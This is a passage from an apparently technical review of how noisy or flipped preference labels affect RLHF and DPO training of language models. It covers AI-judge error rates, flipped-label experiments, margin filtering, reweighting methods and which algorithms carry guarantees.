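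Most of the disagreements behind the upper figure involve ties. The two labellers disagreed on about 267 of 721 comparisons, but they named opposite winners in only about 91. In the other disagreements, one labeller declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

The lower disagreement rate, 19%, has at least two explanations. If every pair had one correct label and each labeller independently flipped it about 11% of the time, two labellers would disagree on 19% of pairs. They would disagree about as often without making any mistakes if 89% of people truly preferred the same response in each pair.

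Easy comparisons help to separate random label flips from close calls. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal chatbots. If people had flipped 20% of their labels regardless of the pair, agreement could never have exceeded 80%. For careful labellers, most disagreement probably comes from close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for.

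The same study also gives a rough measure of how often labellers admit mistakes. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning, and labellers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Choices differed in 15% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 34% when they were included, so labellers would have revised between 5% and 12% of their labels. If these mistakes were random flips, they would multiply the number of labels needed by only 1.2 to 1.7. The estimated error rate could be too high, because people can give up a good answer after reading a fluent argument, or too low, because it leaves out every mistake that GPT-4 shared.

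### Errors and agreement of AI judges

Some tests reveal AI judges' errors directly. In a test of position bias, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. On a set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 graded wrongly 70% of the time with the default prompt, but only 15% when it first wrote its own answer and used that as a reference. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence of current judges' error rates, but they show that a judge can agree with people overall and still fail badly on one kind of question.

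More recent agreement figures are similar to the older ones. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI judges marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 professional tasks met each criterion on a list. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between two experts was 0.589. Between the AI judges and the experts, it was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If "met" and "not met" were equally common, 0.589 would correspond to 79% agreement, close to the 81% on MT-Bench. However, checking an answer against a list is a different task from choosing between two answers, so these figures don't translate directly into a flip rate.

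Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are noise. A figure like this is unsafe to use as the flip rate $p$ in a corrected loss, because annotators in other preference datasets often disagree for sincere reasons. Overstating $p$ exaggerates the learned preferences.

### Online experiments with flipped labels

Experiments avoid having to measure noise by adding a known amount. Few of them train online, and the two earliest discussed here use simulated control tasks. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposes Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which samples several behaviours from the current policy, compares them in pairs and uses each behaviour's share of wins as its reward, so it needs no separate reward model. SPO needed fewer samples than methods that repeatedly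 fit a reward model when the labels were clean, but did only about as well as those methods when labels were randomly flipped.

One likely reason is that a reward model pools labels from similar behaviours, which averages out some of the flips. SPO looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Random flips do not change this target itself, because they shrink every margin without reversing it.

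Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, keep the reward model and try to find the bad labels. They tested their method on six simulated tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm and walking, with ten runs per task. A scripted teacher preferred whichever behaviour had the higher true reward, then flipped the label with a set probability. RIME sorts labels by the probability $P$ that the current reward model gives them:

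- It trains on a label as given if $-\log P$ is below a threshold that adapts during training.
- It reverses the label if $-\log P$ exceeds $3\log 10$, which means that $P$ is below 0.1%.
- It leaves out everything in between.

Cheng and colleagues report that RIME clearly outperformed four existing methods under noisy labels. They also found a weakness specific to online training, where performance dropped sharply when the agent switched from exploring without labels to using a reward model trained on noisy ones. With 30% of labels flipped, performance dropped less and recovered faster if the reward model had already learned to imitate the exploration reward.

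The test suits this kind of filter because the scripted teacher chooses the worse behaviour only when its label is flipped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the better response is preferred with 90% probability, about one in ten clean labels still goes to the worse one. A filter that removes those labels makes the preference look unanimous, so the learner overestimates the reward difference.

For language models, the closest test is Fu and Xue's three-round experiment, in which flipping 30% of the preference labels removed most of the gains from iterative DPO. Their method uses a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier policies as the reference policy, rather than the latest policy, and learns the weights from the preference data. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate rose each round, from 53.0% to 57.4% and then 58.9%, while standard iterative DPO ended at 53.2%.

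However, the gap to clean labels still grew with averaging. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by 5.2, 8.7 and 11.9 percentage points in successive rounds with averaging, and by 5.2, 6.6 and 10.7 points without it. The gap may have grown simply because training on clean labels makes more progress each round. Averaging also raised the win rate by 6.9 points without added flips, so it seems to improve iterative training in general. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall from 55.4% to 53.2% in the last round of standard DPO could be due to chance, but the 10.7-point gap is too large for that.

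Fu and Xue also tested the de-biased log loss with 10% flips. It scored 65.9%, compared with 59.7% for the third round of standard DPO and 63.9% for standard DPO without added flips. Undoing the added flips cannot explain the gain over the run without them, so either the loss helped in some other way or the first round's human labels already contained errors.

When the flip rate was 70%, the win rate fell from 49.2% to 46.7% and then to 42.8%. An online learner trained on mostly wrong labels keeps moving away from the better responses.

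### How quickly performance falls offline

Offline experiments cover more noise rates but leave out the effect of labels on later data. Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and varied the noise rate from 5% to 50%. Below 30% noise, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model's win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise.

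This pattern fits the theory of random flips, since $c^2$ rises slowly at first and then steeply, quadrupling between 40% and 45% noise. Liang and colleagues are describing the steepest part of the curve when they warn that 10% more noise may reduce performance by 30%. The loss would be much smaller at the noise rates that careful human labellers probably have.

Gao and colleagues compared three sources of noise: random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness and errors in an approximate reward model. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. But under each of them the better response is still preferred on average, so the result does not apply to contamination that reverses a preference. They also found that a stronger KL penalty did not help. That makes sense for random flips, because they already keep the policy too close to the reference.

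Im and Li explain why ranking accuracy can hold up for so long. They analyse the early stage of training, for DPO and related losses without any correction, when the data form two well-separated groups with opposite preferences. With $N$ labels, the risk of ranking a new pair wrongly stays near zero as long as

$$p \le \frac12 - K\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where the constant $K$ is smaller when each group is more tightly clustered. Since $\tfrac12 - p = 1/(2c)$, this means that $N/\log N$ has to be at least $4K^2c^2$, so $c^2$ again sets the number of labels. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell at different speeds depending on how the data were distributed. The theorem concerns only which response ranks higher, not the size of the learned preference.

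In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer another reason why noise often does less damage than expected. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. When the policy was free to move far from the reference, the gain in true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. The gain followed the same form when the labels included Bradley-Terry randomness.

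The experiments did not test label flips. If flips only multiply the effective number of labels by $c^2$, where $c = 1 - 2p$, then 300,000 labels at $p = 0.3$ would be worth 48,000, and the gain would fall by only about 8%. Because the gain grows so slowly with the number of labels, label noise would do little harm in large datasets, but this slow growth would not protect against a shared bias.

### Dropping pairs with a small margin

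Developers often discard close comparisons because labellers get those wrong most often. Gao and colleagues tried this by keeping only pairs whose reward difference implied a preference probability above a chosen threshold. At 80%, filtering improved results for Bradley-Terry randomness and reward-model errors, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the true preferences in the experiment, and developers have no such model in practice.

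The online evidence for a margin filter is weaker. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that looks for the same kind of unbeaten policy as SPO. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers per prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and one of its own. The algorithm then keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set margin and trains on them with the DPO loss.

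An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, after controlling for answer length. Varying the minimum margin from 1 to 5 changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points. Removing GPT-4o's answers, or the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, lowered it by 6 to 10 points. The margin therefore seems to matter less than where the responses come from. Each result is from a single run. GPT-4o was also both the teacher and the final judge, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

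Margin filtering also breaks the assumption that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or another known link function. Suppose one answer's true rating is 0.5 higher than the other's, and the error in the rated difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The label is then wrong 31% of the time. If the developer keeps only rated differences of at least 2, about 7% of such pairs remain, and 8.5% of their labels are wrong. Filtering reduces label errors, but it also makes the better answer appear to win 91.5% of comparisons instead of 69%, which nearly triples the fitted reward difference.

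The same filter makes a systematic bias worse. If two answers are equally good but the judge adds 1.5 to the rating of the longer one, 93% of labels favour the longer answer before filtering and 99.9% afterwards. The filter also keeps 31% of these pairs, more than four times the share it keeps of pairs with a genuine difference of 0.5.

The version of DNO with a guarantee has no such filter. It trains towards soft targets that depend on the difference between two win rates. That difference is at most 1, so without rescaling no target exceeds 73%. The practical version treats every label that passes the filter as certain, and Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to it.

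### Relabelling and reweighting suspect pairs

Other methods keep most of the data but change how much each label counts. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct and use it to weight the loss. If the flip rate is known and the policy gives a label probability $P$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{label is correct}) = \frac{(1-p)\,P}{(1-p)\,P + p\,(1-P)}.$$

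At a flip rate of $p = 0.3$ and an implied reward difference of 3, a label that agrees with the policy has a 98% probability of being correct, and one that contradicts it has a 10% probability. Weighting the DPO loss for the label by this probability, and the loss for the reversed label by the remainder, gives exactly the same update as the noise-aware log loss. Reweighting in this form is therefore consistent with the theory of random flips.

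Cao and colleagues also estimate annotators' reliability, and prove that their method recovers it if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, which is a strong condition early in training. They report gains of up to 7.0% in AlpacaEval 2 win rate with Mistral and Llama 3 models.

Liang and colleagues alternate between training and dropping the pairs with the highest loss. They note that the ordinary DPO loss is poor at finding flipped labels. With 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the model's predicted preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a flipped label is sure to have a higher loss than a clean one. Their replacement loss weights each label by a multiple of

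$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1 + k\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the policy's implied reward for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one, and $k \ge 1$ is a setting. When $k$ is large, labels that strongly contradict the policy have little effect.

In tests on three datasets with 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 2 models, 40% artificial noise lowered the win rate by at most 4%. But this loss function does not recover the true preference. With $k = 10$ and unlimited labels on a pair, a clean 60% preference becomes 85% in the fitted model. A 90% preference that label flips have reduced to 66% becomes 91%, which is close to the true value only by coincidence. The method is useful for finding the better response, but the resulting policy no longer reflects the size of the reward difference.

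Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for ties as well as clean and flipped labels. Their loss mixes the three cases according to how far the policy's implied difference lies above or below a running average. Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, their method's average win rate against plain DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. They call the method online because the running average changes during training, but the preference data are fixed.

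Measuring each pair against the average always makes some labels look suspicious, even in clean data. The choice of which labels to reverse also depends on the policy, so the policy's errors can reinforce themselves. Several of these methods therefore start with a warm-up. Cho and colleagues begin with plain DPO. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, Xu and colleagues found a warm-up vital for their model of pair-dependent flips.

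Comparisons between these methods give inconsistent results. When Cho and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of seven benchmarks. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 cases across three models, which is consistent with the theory that it pushes preferences further towards an even split.

### Which algorithms with guarantees have run on language models

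Researchers have tested XPO, the exploratory version of DPO for clean labels, on language models several times. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares it with VPO and other methods on Llama and Mistral models, over three rounds with a reward model as the labeller. The evidence that exploration helps is still mixed. Xie and colleagues found that iterative DPO without a bonus got clearly worse on an academic benchmark, while XPO did not. Chen and colleagues found that the final academic scores of XPO and iterative DPO differed by about one point at most.

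Even these tests use a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. XPO's guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds an exact optimum after every label, while the experiments take gradient steps on three large batches. Other algorithms change more between theory and experiment. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee for one algorithm but trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a lighter one, which approximates the opponent instead of solving for it.

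The table lists the main online algorithms discussed so far and the largest tests of each.

| Algorithm | Noise covered by its guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | None | Language models, online |
| SE-POPO | None | Language model, online |
| Greedy sampling | None | Simulation with six responses |
| DPO-COV | Limited total error | Language model, online, no added noise |
| PrivXPO | Random flips | Only its loss, offline, on GPT2-large |
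| SquareXPO | Flips and contamination | Only its loss, offline, on GPT2-large |
| Wu and colleagues' two-policy method | Random flips | Only an offline counterpart, on a small Llama model |
| RCDB | Limited number of adversarial flips | Simulation with 32 options |
| RoSMID | Misjudgements that fade | Simulation in five dimensions |
| Training against the worst plausible judge | Bounded errors on every pair | Simulation with seven parameters |

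Weng and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and suggest testing larger models and more kinds of noise next. None of the online language-model runs in the table used deliberately corrupted labels. Fu and Xue's experiment did, but neither iterative DPO with a changing reference nor their averaging method has a regret guarantee under flipped labels.
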